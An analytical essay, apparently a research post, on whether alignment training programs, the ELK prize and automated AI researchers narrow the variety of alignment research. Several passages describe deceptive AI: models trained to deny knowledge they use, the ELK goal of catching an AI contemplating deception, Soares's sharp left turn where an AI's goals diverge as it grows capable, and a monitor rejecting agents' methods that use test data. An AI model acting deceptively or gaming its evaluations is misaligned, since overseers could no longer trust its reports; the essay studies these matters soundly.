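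Even if the grouping is right, the entrants had good reasons to think alike that were unrelated to their training. They had all read the same long report, which contained worked examples of strategies, and one of the six families came directly from an idea in it. ARC had also told them that it preferred methods based on a model's internal structure. The six families may also be the first ideas that occur to a competent person who thinks about ELK for 20 hours, as we would expect from Shimi's remark about obvious directions.

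The contest is therefore decent evidence that many newcomers, given the same problem, have similar ideas about it. It provides very little evidence about whether they would have chosen the same problem. All 197 submissions addressed ELK because the contest required it, so they would have belonged to one agenda even if the solutions had been completely different.

### Did the prize pull people toward ELK?

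Showing that the prize reduced the variety of research agendas would require knowing what the entrants would otherwise have done that winter and what they did afterwards, and ARC did not collect information on either. Some entrants would have worked on another alignment problem, but others were new to the field and might have done no alignment research at all.

The contest itself took little time, even relative to the size of the alignment field in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, spent 20 to 30 hours understanding the problem and writing his proposals. If each of the 197 proposals took 25 hours, the total would be about 4,900 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work by one person. Any serious loss of variety would have to come from people who stayed with ELK, or with ARC's way of thinking, after February.

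ARC hoped for this kind of effect. It described the contest as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", and one of its main aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and that he was "a bit desperate" to improve its chances. He co-headed a major funder, so his advice probably had some influence on people who hoped to work in the field.

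ARC and Karnofsky were promoting the prize. The closest thing to a criticism came at least nine months after ARC's report, from an entrant who had moved to Berkeley shortly before the contest. The entrant recalled a whole subculture around ELK, in which many junior researchers used it to test whether they suited theoretical work. The entrant thought it had a major influence on how a new cohort approached alignment and had some sympathy for the argument that it reduced independent thinking, but was grateful for it on balance. Another reader, reviewing ARC's report in retrospect, listed among its strengths that it got lots of people to look at the same thing at the same time.

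*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, by Larsen and Akash, does not include ELK among its examples of poorly understood agendas. So the stronger claim, that the prize drew newcomers away from other agendas, is an inference. It is plausible because ELK got a lot of attention and few other problems were as well defined, but the evidence for it is one person's uncertain recollection.

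### The case for prizes

Karnofsky thought ELK was an unusually good way to start learning alignment theory because there was little earlier research to read and ARC's report gave several examples of moves to imitate. He also argued that alignment theory lacks natural feedback, so people can spend years on ideas that don't work without finding out. In the ELK game, they usually find out quickly, through a counterexample. ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, however basic, and to tell people who sent a rough outline whether it was on track.

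One commenter under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* thanked ARC for the contest and wrote that they had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

The contest was still hard to enter. Karnofsky warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, which were set out in a dense document that nobody had tested for clarity. He had almost no formal technical education, yet ARC judged his early proposals worth $15,000, though he could not collect the money because he sat on its board. His result is weaker evidence in favor of open contests than it seems, because he had discussed AI safety with Christiano for years and commented on a draft of the report.

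ARC hoped to reach people who wrongly assumed they were not qualified. The list of winners is only partial evidence that it did. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar already did alignment research at DeepMind, Abram Demski worked at MIRI, and Beth Barnes was about to become a MATS mentor. Others were much less known, but ARC did not publish their backgrounds, so it is hard to say how many came from outside the usual networks. One first-round winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, though he came from OpenAI.

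The story that best supports the defenders is about Tamera, who did not win a prize. The entrant who recalled the ELK subculture was a friend of hers and invited her to Berkeley so that they could work on the problem together. The contest brought her into the field. She got to know the researchers there, moved to the city and later joined Anthropic, where she worked on a different problem, monitoring the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This is one anecdote, and nobody has collected the cases that went the other way.

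### What became of ELK

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Soon after the contest, a member of ARC put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about one in three. No contest proposal turned out to be one. ARC moved on to a more mathematical question that it called central to its approach to ELK: how to make sensible estimates by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

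Some contest entrants kept working on related problems in MATS. One scholar, mentored by Hubinger and Gao, wrote a long explanation of Demski's winning proposal, which was the only one in its category. The explanation included some attempts to repair the proposal, but the scholar said very little of the content was original. A critic could reasonably cite this as a newcomer spending time on an established researcher's idea, although the idea was unusual and few people had understood it.

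Other researchers studied ELK experimentally. In December 2022, Collin Burns and three co-authors described a way to look for truth inside a language model without using human answers. They gave the model yes-or-no questions paired with each possible answer, and searched its internal activity for a signal that consistently corresponded to "true" for one answer and "false" for the other. Since nobody labeled the answers, the method did not directly reward copying human beliefs. But many signals other than truth fit the same pattern. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma (one of the ELK contest's winners) and colleagues at DeepMind showed that such methods may pick up whatever feature is most prominent, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. This problem is much like the human simulator.

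In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and Emil Ryd, who were MATS trainees, and their colleagues trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The team then compared ways of getting the secret out. One of the most effective was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. Methods that inspected the model's internal activity also helped in some cases.

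*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues, comes closer to the original proposal. They trained a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English, which is roughly what a reporter does. The trained model could recover some facts that the other model had learned in training, even when those facts appeared nowhere in the text the other model was processing.

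The researchers in these experiments know the secret, so they can tell when a method works. In the 2021 problem nobody knows the answer, so a reporter could pass every test of this kind and still be a human simulator on the questions people can't check. The newer work studies which methods help with existing models and leaves the worst case unsolved.

Sam Marks won the largest first-round award, for a theoretical idea about continuity, and co-authored both 2025 papers. He kept working on the problem but moved from conceptual to applied research.

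## The 2022 argument for funding varied and conceptual research

Most entrants in the ELK contest proposed ideas that ARC had already considered. Shimi wanted the field to recruit people who would propose different ones, and he explained why in the July 2022 essay for Conjecture on the thinking behind Refine. The essay was partly an argument for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, was paying for Refine's first cohort, and Shimi hoped to repeat and enlarge the program if it worked.

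### Why he wanted many approaches

Shimi thought that no current approach was likely to solve alignment, especially if AGI came soon. He also thought that hard discoveries had often come from combining partial evidence from many different approaches to a problem, rather than from the insight of one genius. If alignment is that sort of problem, a field with only a few approaches will miss evidence it needs. He focused on conceptual researchers because he thought most new approaches came from them and because they were hard to find.

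Shimi had made the historical argument at more length earlier that year, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Their joint conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi's other examples included Copernicus, whose sun-centered astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's, and Einstein, who was less of a mathematician than Poincaré but better at finding the evidence hidden in known physics. Shimi thought ten different alignment researchers would find more than ten copies of whichever one you liked most, because any one person's way of finding evidence eventually yields less and less.

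He also pointed readers to Hasok Chang's history of chemistry, *Is Water H2O?*, for a more detailed case. Around 1800, chemists passed an electric current through water and saw hydrogen appear at one wire and oxygen at the other, inches away. If the current was splitting water molecules, both gases should have appeared in the same place. One chemist decided that electricity was combining with water to make the gases. Others thought the current carried one gas invisibly across, or that a chain of molecules swapped partners from one wire to the other.

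None of these explanations was good enough, and chemists kept working with several rival systems for much of the century. The modern answer is that water contains charged particles, which react at the wires. Svante Arrhenius reached it by combining ideas from three of the systems. Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have combined them if chemists had settled on one system early on.

This is a good example of variety paying off, but Shimi also knew of cases where it was not needed. Physicists got very far with a single approach in Newtonian mechanics, and so did linguists in reconstructing the ancestor of the Indo-European languages. He thought variety helps when evidence is scattered and matters less when one method has found a rich supply of it. He expected the evidence about alignment to be scattered, which is a reasonable guess about a field with no agreed foundations, but nobody can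 check it in advance.

Shimi's examples also have a selection problem, since historians mostly write about the ideas that worked. A commenter under *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* agreed that many great ideas had first looked like garbage, but was willing to bet that many bad ideas had too. The commenter saw another difference between alignment and these examples. A scientist who follows a strange idea may end up solving some other important problem, which history counts as a success, but alignment researchers have to solve alignment itself.

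### What kept new approaches out

Shimi named three obstacles to more varied conceptual research. Only the first, the ontological commitments that newcomers pick up from mentors, had to do with training.

The second was a set of mistaken beliefs about who could do the work. He thought candidates and the people running programs tended to assume that a conceptual researcher had to know all the earlier literature, master math and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He argued that the field had more breadth than depth, so knowing a few key ideas mattered more than reading everything. He also argued that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic math and philosophy, and that people could learn the machine learning they needed or choose an approach that didn't rely on it. If he was right, these beliefs reduced variety before any course began, since the people who weren't put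 off would tend to have similar educations.

The third was a lack of feedback. Established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers got almost none. The main alternative was to ask a researcher directly, but most newcomers did not know one. Without feedback, it was hard to stay motivated or to tell whether an idea was relevant to the central problem.

Fixing the third obstacle can make the first one worse. Established researchers are best able to comment on a conceptual idea, but they judge it by their own commitments. ARC's contest, for example, gave newcomers unusually quick feedback, but that feedback reflected ARC's view of what counts as progress.

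Shimi proposed using generalist mentors, who understand alignment well, have no agenda to pass on, and can see something valuable and something wrong in almost any approach. For the time being, he was the only one. He hoped to make as few assumptions as possible about the nature of the problem while still steering participants toward the hard part. That required a view of what the hard part was, and Shimi thought alignment was about dealing with "unbounded optimization", meaning an AI that pursues some goal without limit. His participants would probably still absorb some assumptions, though fewer than an apprentice would.

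### How he compared the programs

Shimi said he was excited about all the existing programs. He thought each was aimed at a different problem from the one he cared about:

- MATS followed an "accelerated PhD model". It directed newcomers heavily toward current commitments and did not push them to try completely new things.
- AI Safety Camp's earlier editions lacked detailed feedback from generalist mentors. The latest one had followed the accelerated PhD model and so had the same weakness as MATS.
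- PIBBSS did aim for diversity, but not directly at producing new conceptual researchers or new approaches. He thought its fellows would be good people to recruit from.
- AGISF taught people about the field, from Ngo's point of view, and did not try to produce research.

Shimi's judgment of AI Safety Camp is the most credible of these, because he had been involved in the edition he criticized. His description of MATS fits its organizers' plans for the summer but leaves out their hope that scholars would later develop their own agendas. Nobody could yet tell whether they would, since the first large cohort was still in training.

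His complaint was about the mix of programs, and he was not asking MATS to become more like Refine. In August he wrote that MATS looked for people who thought much like a mentor, while keeping enough diversity for useful disagreement. PIBBSS looked for new ways of thinking that existing researchers could already see a use for, and Refine looked for ways of thinking the field did not have. He was glad the field finally had all three. Evidence that MATS trained people well would therefore not have addressed his complaint.

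### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Investors spread their money over several assets so that one failure does not ruin them, and the same reasoning applies to research. Suppose there are ten approaches to alignment and each has a 5% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one works is therefore

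1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Correlation lowers this quickly, even though each approach is as promising as before.

| How the ten approaches are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All independent | 40% |
| Five pairs, each pair standing or falling together | 23% |
| All ten standing or falling together | 5% |

The 5% is made up, but the comparison shows why someone might fund an idea that looks worse than the existing ones. If the ten approaches succeed or fail together, an eleventh of the same kind adds nothing, while an independent approach with only a 2% chance of working would add almost two percentage points to the overall chance of success. The benefit depends on newcomers bringing independent ideas, and Wentworth argued that September that newcomers' bets were correlated from the start.

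Putting everyone on the best approach would beat ten independent approaches if it raised that approach's chance of success from 5% to more than 40%. Ten times as many people would therefore have to make success about eight times as likely. If each doubling of the workforce made success half again as likely, ten times the people would raise the chance to about 19%, far short of 40%. That is a little less than the five pairs achieve but much better than ten approaches that fail together, so the case for variety is weakest where the approaches differ mostly in superficial ways. Concentrating people could also easily be worthwhile for projects that need a large team before they produce anything.

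A success also helps only if the field can recognize it. If researchers recognized a solution among their ten approaches only half the time, the 40% would fall to 20%. This is a serious problem in conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to show whether an approach works. ARC could show that a proposal failed by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one did not prove that the proposal worked. The problem is probably worst for unfamiliar approaches, because few people understand them well enough to judge them. Concentrating on one approach would give it more competent judges, although they might all make the same mistakes.

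Shimi's argument differed somewhat from the portfolio argument, which treats each approach as succeeding or failing by itself. He expected a solution to combine pieces of several approaches that had each failed, so an approach with no chance of solving alignment alone could still contribute. The portfolio calculation leaves out this benefit, but it also leaves out the difficulty of getting people to understand one another's work. Shimi saw that difficulty in infra-Bayesianism, which he worried was so general that it was hard to share.

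### Models of divided scientific labor

Philosophers of science have studied when a research community should divide its effort among different methods. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), considered scientists choosing between two methods, where each extra person on a method helps less than the one before. It is often best for the community if some of them use the less promising method, even if everyone agrees which one that is. But if each scientist picks the method most likely to work, they all choose the same one. Kitcher found that a desire for credit can lead some scientists to choose the other method, because they have a better chance of making the discovery themselves where fewer people are working.

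Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two options, watch how often each one succeeds, and see some of their colleagues' results. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can make the whole group drop the better option, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that shared less, or whose members began with strong opinions, kept trying both options for longer and more often settled on the right one. The diversity has to be temporary, though, and combining limited sharing with strong opinions was harmful because the disagreement lasted too long.

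Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested this model under a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard to learn about because there are few scientists, each collects little data, and the two options are nearly equally good. In easier conditions, full communication was faster and about as reliable as sharing less.

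Alignment in 2022 had few researchers and little data, which is some reason to think a shared syllabus could do this kind of harm. But these results come from models, not from data about alignment. The scientists in Zollman's model get noisy but unbiased evidence of how good each option is, while a person who proposed a new theory of agency in 2022 got, at most, the opinions of a few other researchers.

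### Mentors, weak work and deadlines

Even people who wanted more variety had practical objections to pursuing it directly. One was that mentors' time was scarce, which was why MATS preferred to start scholars on their mentors' projects. Shimi agreed that conceptual researchers had little time and thought generalist mentors could save some of it, but generalists were even scarcer. Refine's first cohort had five people, compared with 31 scholars in MATS that summer, and Shimi still wanted established researchers to judge their work.

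Another objection was that untrained people would do weak work. The commenter who predicted garbage warned that pushing too hard for variety could produce "wacky approaches that abandoned too much principled thinking too early", and admitted sometimes making this mistake. The commenter thought the best way to get variety was to have many people think carefully about the problem and let their differences emerge, but still supported creating places where people could look for new approaches, because working on existing ideas was so much easier.

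Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) described a related failure. By far the most common mistake he saw among alignment researchers was looking for a clever way around the hard parts instead of tackling them, usually by handing them to a future AI and then "just" trying to align that AI. If newcomers tend to do this, asking them for original agendas may produce many new ways to avoid the same difficulty. The early evidence did not support Shimi's side. He reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that two of the five participants left with research bets of their own, neither radically different from established approaches.

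The third objection was that there might not be enough time. Shimi noted that many people with short timelines expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2037. He admitted that fundamental science had usually been much too slow for such a deadline, but he took this as a reason to speed science up, for instance by studying what had held it back in the past. But faster science would help an old approach as much as a new one, and the old one is already several years ahead.

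His better answer is his starting premise that every existing approach will fall short, which would give the head start little value. So the disagreement is mostly about whether more work can repair the current approaches. Someone who thinks it can, and who expects AGI in five years, should want newcomers to join an existing agenda and study it in depth.

### Soares and the problem that most plans skip

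In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI went through more than a dozen researchers' plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and argued that most of them failed to address the same central problem. He also thought the field was neglecting something, but his concern was this problem rather than variety in general.

He called that problem the sharp left turn. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that its good behavior would not carry over in the same way. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but once people became generally capable, they invented birth control. Similarly, an AI trained to do what its developers want in many environments might pursue something else once it became much more capable. In an earlier post, *A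 central AI alignment problem*, he argued that working out how to aim an AGI at anything was harder than deciding where to aim it, and that almost nobody was working on the technical problems he considered most central.

Soares applied this test to ELK, for example, which researchers hope will produce a reporter that reveals when an AI starts to contemplate deception, so that developers can train the deception away. He objected that the AI might gain its new abilities by some route other than training, much as people gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes, so further training might not correct it quickly enough. The reporter might also become unable to read the AI's new concepts. If it became capable enough to keep up, developers would then have to keep it honest through its own left turn.

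He had similar complaints about plans to train AI to be truthful and plans to replace AGI with many narrow services. In his view, the first assumed that developers could already aim an AGI at a chosen concept, and the second was an attempt to avoid the problem. He thought better of Wentworth's natural abstractions, which he said would solve a big part of the problem if they worked, although he doubted they would. He also approved of interpretability and some of the mathematical work MIRI supported, but thought interpretability researchers were not ambitious enough. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of these plans, since most of the conversations in his post were imaginary and he had checked only a few with the people concerned.

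Soares accepted the portfolio argument. He would start to think the odds might be favorable if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each as relevant as natural abstractions, even if he doubted every one. If the hundred agendas were independent, each would need only about a 0.7% chance of success to make at least one success more likely than not. But he thought most of the field's working hours went to other kinds of work. He forecast "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

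In Soares's view, ten very different agendas could all depend on the same assumption, that the sharp left turn would not happen. He wanted varied attempts at a single problem. Shimi partly agreed. He put Soares's earlier post on Refine's reading list, and a week after his own essay he wrote that variety in approaches and in ways of formulating a problem was usually valuable, but that variety in the problem itself was risky because people drift to easier problems. He was less strict than Soares about what counted as an attempt, though. He disagreed with ELK's constraints and with each proposed solution, but valued the discussion it had caused.

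How much this matters depends on how likely the left turn is. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10% chance of working if there is no left turn and no chance if there is one. Now replace five of them with agendas that address the problem directly, which are harder and have a 5% chance of working whether or not there is a left turn. Assume that, apart from the effect of the left turn, each agenda succeeds or fails independently of the others.

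| Chance of a sharp left turn | At least one of the original ten works | At least one works after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 51% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 90% | 7% | 26% |

Someone who shares Soares's fears should badly want the replacement, while someone who thinks a left turn is unlikely should refuse it. Soares knew that many colleagues thought it unlikely, and he imagined someone with the technical intuitions of Ngo or Rohin Shah of DeepMind telling him he was overconfident. He answered that the problem would arise by default, and that training carefully and hoping for the best did not begin to address it. He was glad that some people were working on ways around the problem, as long as somebody was working on the problem itself.

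All the agendas also assume that alignment can be solved, and they would fail together if it can't. Another commenter under *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* thought the field should support at least a few "oddballs" trying to prove that it can't be solved, much as Gödel ended the hope of a complete and consistent mathematics. Their work wouldn't improve the chance of finding a solution, but if they found a proof, everyone else would know to stop looking. The commenter later reported that Shimi was open to the idea.

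## The September 2022 claim that newcomers begin with the same ideas

Some people in 2022 thought funders should pay almost everyone who wanted to try alignment research. They compared it to venture capital, where a few companies produce most of the returns and investors can't reliably pick them in advance, so it makes sense to place many uncorrelated bets. Wentworth (2022) replied in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that the bets would be correlated, because most newcomers began with the same few ideas. He had spent the summer training people in MATS, and he warned at the top of the post that it contained "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions."

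### What newcomers first suggested

Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggested training an AI to help with alignment. The AI might interpret what goes on inside another AI, look for problems in another AI's plans, or help people design an aligned system. Newcomers who knew fewer of the standard arguments tended to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems until they stopped appearing.

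People who leaned toward theory, or who knew an older style of AI, tended to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward and the machine learns behavior that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person and infers what reward they are pursuing. If a woman walks past one café every day to reach another, the machine infers that she prefers the second. It may be wrong, since she may never have noticed the first. In the cooperative version, Russell's game, she can also teach the machine what she wants. Wentworth's first idea, in about 2016, was a variant of this.

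He thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, though philosophers seemed to be faster. He had been faster too, but he had already spent about five years on related problems, which he thought had saved him three or four years. He expected people to take longer if they became absorbed in the details of one approach, and guessed that this was a particular problem at organizations with a specific agenda, such as Redwood and OpenAI. He thought people would learn faster at Conjecture or DeepMind, where colleagues held more varied views of alignment.

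Wentworth gave no counts to support any of this. If the 75% is right, the effective number of first ideas among newcomers from machine learning can't be more than about 1.8, even if no two people in the other quarter started with the same idea. The five-year figure is less reliable because it depends on what Wentworth considered useful, and he thought many alignment researchers were avoiding the hard parts of the problem.

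### Alike before any training

The programs can't have caused a similarity that was already there when people applied. If Wentworth was right, the programs might even reduce it by getting newcomers past the common ideas sooner. Shimi feared that mentors would replace newcomers' different ways of thinking with their own, but Wentworth's post suggests that newcomers' thinking varied less than Shimi assumed, at least in their first proposals.

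By Wentworth's account, newcomers' first ideas depended on what they had studied, and those ideas had been even worse before Yudkowsky wrote the "sequences", a long series of essays that many people in the field had read. Shared reading had therefore already changed which ideas newcomers had in common, so Wentworth's post doesn't show that people converge before they have learned anything about alignment.

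AGISF may have had a similar effect. Someone who finished the course and then proposed training an AI to find flaws in another AI's plan might have been extending the course's readings on debate. Wentworth didn't record which newcomers had taken the course, so his 75% could partly reflect its influence. Asking people for their best idea before they opened the syllabus would help separate the course's influence from the ideas they already had.

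### A summer with about a dozen trainees

*MATS Models*, Wentworth's description of his methods that summer, describes teams of three trainees, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" who wrote up the work and helped the others explain their ideas. When a teammate had a vague intuition, the distillitator was supposed to ask for concrete examples and repeat the idea back, without suggesting solutions or objections. Wentworth thought vague ideas were fragile and that a listener could easily replace one with an idea of their own. This was a sensible precaution against the kind of influence Shimi described.

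Other exercises were meant to find flaws in ideas. In the Alignment Game Tree, which resembles ARC's builder-breaker game, a group lists strategies for solving alignment, ways each could fail, patches for those failures, and ways the patches could fail. One branch might start with an AI that checks another AI's plans. The checker may learn to approve whatever people would approve, so someone adds a second checker, which may miss the same problems. Once the tree gets too big to manage, the group looks for difficulties that recur across branches.

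Wentworth also spent two days running an exercise called "train a shoulder John". He gave trainees intensive feedback so they could learn to predict his reactions, as if he were sitting on their shoulder. They spent a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. Wentworth found these exercises demanding and didn't think most groups should copy them. He expected most of the rest of the program to work with far more people.

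He encouraged trainees to switch to new problems and strategies, and most did so several times. When someone later asked him about a planned house for AI safety researchers in Berlin, he recommended counting such switches as a measure of progress, but warned that the measure would fail if people began to aim for it.

Wentworth estimated that the program saved the median participant about three years, because their project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He had no comparison group, and he was judging people he had taught. Trainees who have practiced predicting a mentor's objections will probably propose projects that the mentor objects to less, whether or not the projects are better. He planned to expand the training for the next round of MATS, though he later had doubts about it.

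### Whole research topics

Hubinger disagreed that the common ideas were bad. He thought training AIs to help with alignment was a reasonable direction with many open problems, and he offered to make the best case for it to Wentworth. In his view, newcomers were wrong to treat "entire research topics unto themselves" as solutions. Wentworth replied to several other commenters but not to Hubinger.

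If Hubinger is right that "train an AI to help" is a whole field, two newcomers who propose it may end up doing work as different as interpretability and debate. The 75% would then describe a shared starting point, and the effective number of agendas could be much higher than 1.8. One commenter, Nicholas Kross, had done the shoulder John exercise with someone at a conference and concluded, much as Hubinger had argued, that his research ideas were really research topics. He said the exercise and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had led him to study the main problems in more depth.

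### Dismissing an idea too soon

Another commenter worried that researchers rejected ideas because they might fail, even though perhaps no idea was guaranteed to work. Wentworth answered that surprises are certain in a new field, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. He thought newcomers too often dismissed a counterexample as unlikely without asking what other failures it pointed to.

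Quintin Pope replied that it is very hard to reason correctly about such things without experiments. He thought the alignment community was too quick to dismiss useful ideas, often for wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making you smile would probably fail, but said that even for an idea this bad, nobody had explained clearly and mechanistically why it had to. Wentworth answered that nobody could prove such things in a pre-paradigmatic field and that researchers didn't need proof to decide what to work on. One or two people might pursue an idea that looked unlikely to work, to make a different bet from everyone else, he said, but the rest should ignore it.

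This is a reasonable way to divide up a field if people judge what looks unlikely fairly independently. If they all learned those judgments from the same few sources, they will neglect the same ideas, and one or two people may not be enough to discover the mistake.

Radford Neal worried that the training itself might lead newcomers to stop questioning a standard objection they kept hearing from a mentor, when perhaps the field needed someone to notice that the objection was wrong. He thought it was easier to argue with a paper than with a mentor. GeneSmith added that a prestigious fast track would attract the most talented newcomers, leaving few of them to work things out another way.

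To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a standard objection is wrong, and each newcomer who hasn't heard it has an independent 5% chance of discovering the mistake by working on the idea. Among 50 such newcomers, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If all 50 hear the objection first, and that lowers each person's chance to 0.5%, the group's chance falls to about 22%. If 20 of the 50 never hear it, the group's chance is about 69%, so even a minority outside the program helps a lot.

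Wentworth said Neal had misunderstood the method. Apart from the few days of intensive feedback, Wentworth said very little to trainees about their ideas, because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He thought people should practice with peers they felt free to question, and learn to find the holes in their own plans. GeneSmith accepted this answer.

### The advisor on the shoulder

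Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the most important part of the shoulder exercise might be keeping the imagined advisor separate from one's own thinking. He had the impression that alignment research had probably suffered on average because too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's ontology, his way of dividing up the world. This resembles Shimi's worry about ontological commitments, though here the teacher may never have met the student.

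Wentworth said he had chosen the exercise partly to keep the two apart. Several times when he disagreed with a participant, they replied that their "John model" had predicted the objection. He took this as evidence that participants could hold his view in mind without adopting it, but admitted that it didn't directly show they had a separate ontology.

It is weak evidence on Kulveit's point, because a trainee can reject Wentworth's verdict on a project and still have learned from him which questions to ask about it. For example, the two might disagree about whether a plan would survive a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, while both assume that this is the right test.

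### How teaching criticism can make people alike

Criticism can spread a shared outlook even if nobody recommends an agenda, because it can lead everyone to rule out the same ideas. If 15 of 20 newcomers share one idea and the other five each have a different one, the effective number of ideas is about 1.7. If criticism persuades the 15 to abandon the common idea and they spread evenly over five new ones, the effective number rises to 8. But if all 20 apply the same objections and find only two new ideas that survive, with 12 people choosing one and eight the other, the effective number is about 1.9. This second group would score better on Wentworth's measure, since all 20 switched projects instead of 15.

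Working with peers reduces deference to a mentor but doesn't remove this problem. Wentworth suggested that peer groups also read work by more experienced people, such as Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, a catalog of reasons why alignment is likely to fail. Trainees who all use that list to criticize one another's plans will tend to find the same flaws and may miss those that aren't on it.

Funding can also push applicants away from crowded ideas. David Manheim said in the comments that almost anyone promising could already get money to learn for a few months, but that someone who wanted to pursue only one of the ideas Wentworth listed wouldn't get funding without a really great argument. That requirement gives a few reviewers' opinions about those ideas much more influence than a mentor's comment would have.

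### The objection to asking an AI

In March 2023, Wentworth explained his case against the most common idea in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* It begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth argued that people who hand alignment to an AI would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell a real expert from a confident fake. Trial and error wouldn't help, because they wouldn't notice when the work had failed.

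A more capable or more honest AI does little about the client's ignorance, so he advised anyone who hoped to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves. A later reviewer of the post objected that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, so a careful client can benefit from an expert who knows more. But the reviewer doubted that every AI company would be careful, and imagined a reckless one following reckless advice from its own AI.

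### Automated researchers in 2026

Three and a half years after Wentworth's first post, AI companies were doing a version of what the newcomers had proposed. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. The following month Anthropic announced a more ambitious project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). Nine copies of its model Claude looked for ways to train a strong AI using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means no better than the weaker AI and 1 means as good as training on correct answers. Two of the human authors had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But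 when the team tried one of their best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

A larger study followed in August: Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude agents ten kinds of misbehavior to reduce, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each one, the agents worked as follows:

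1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring AI checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks.
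5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one benchmark, and it was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

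According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated test that puts a model through adversarial conversations, they did better than no training in almost every comparison.

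The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents because Chen and colleagues gave participants up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while each winning method was the best of about 150. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas averaged 20%, but the best human idea came much closer to the agents' result. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

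Like the newcomers, the agents mostly had the same idea. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the effective number of methods was only about 1.04. They took this approach from published research, much as newcomers might take ideas from a syllabus.

This didn't seem to hurt. The breadth of the agents' search was unrelated to their scores, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help. In the April study, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions quickly settled on a few approaches, and that assigning different directions led to faster progress and a better final score. When the August team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the result in Petri was much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. So variety sometimes helps even when agents get a score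 for every attempt. Conceptual researchers get no such score, and we can't tell from these experiments how much variety they need.

### What the August study leaves open

Hubinger's description of the common idea as a research topic has held up well, because people have since made measurable progress on it. Wentworth's objection is mostly about a harder case than the one Chen and colleagues studied. They deliberately chose failures with public benchmarks, so the client could judge a method by its score without fully understanding it. The paper version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and contrasts this work with harder-to-check problems such as ELK.

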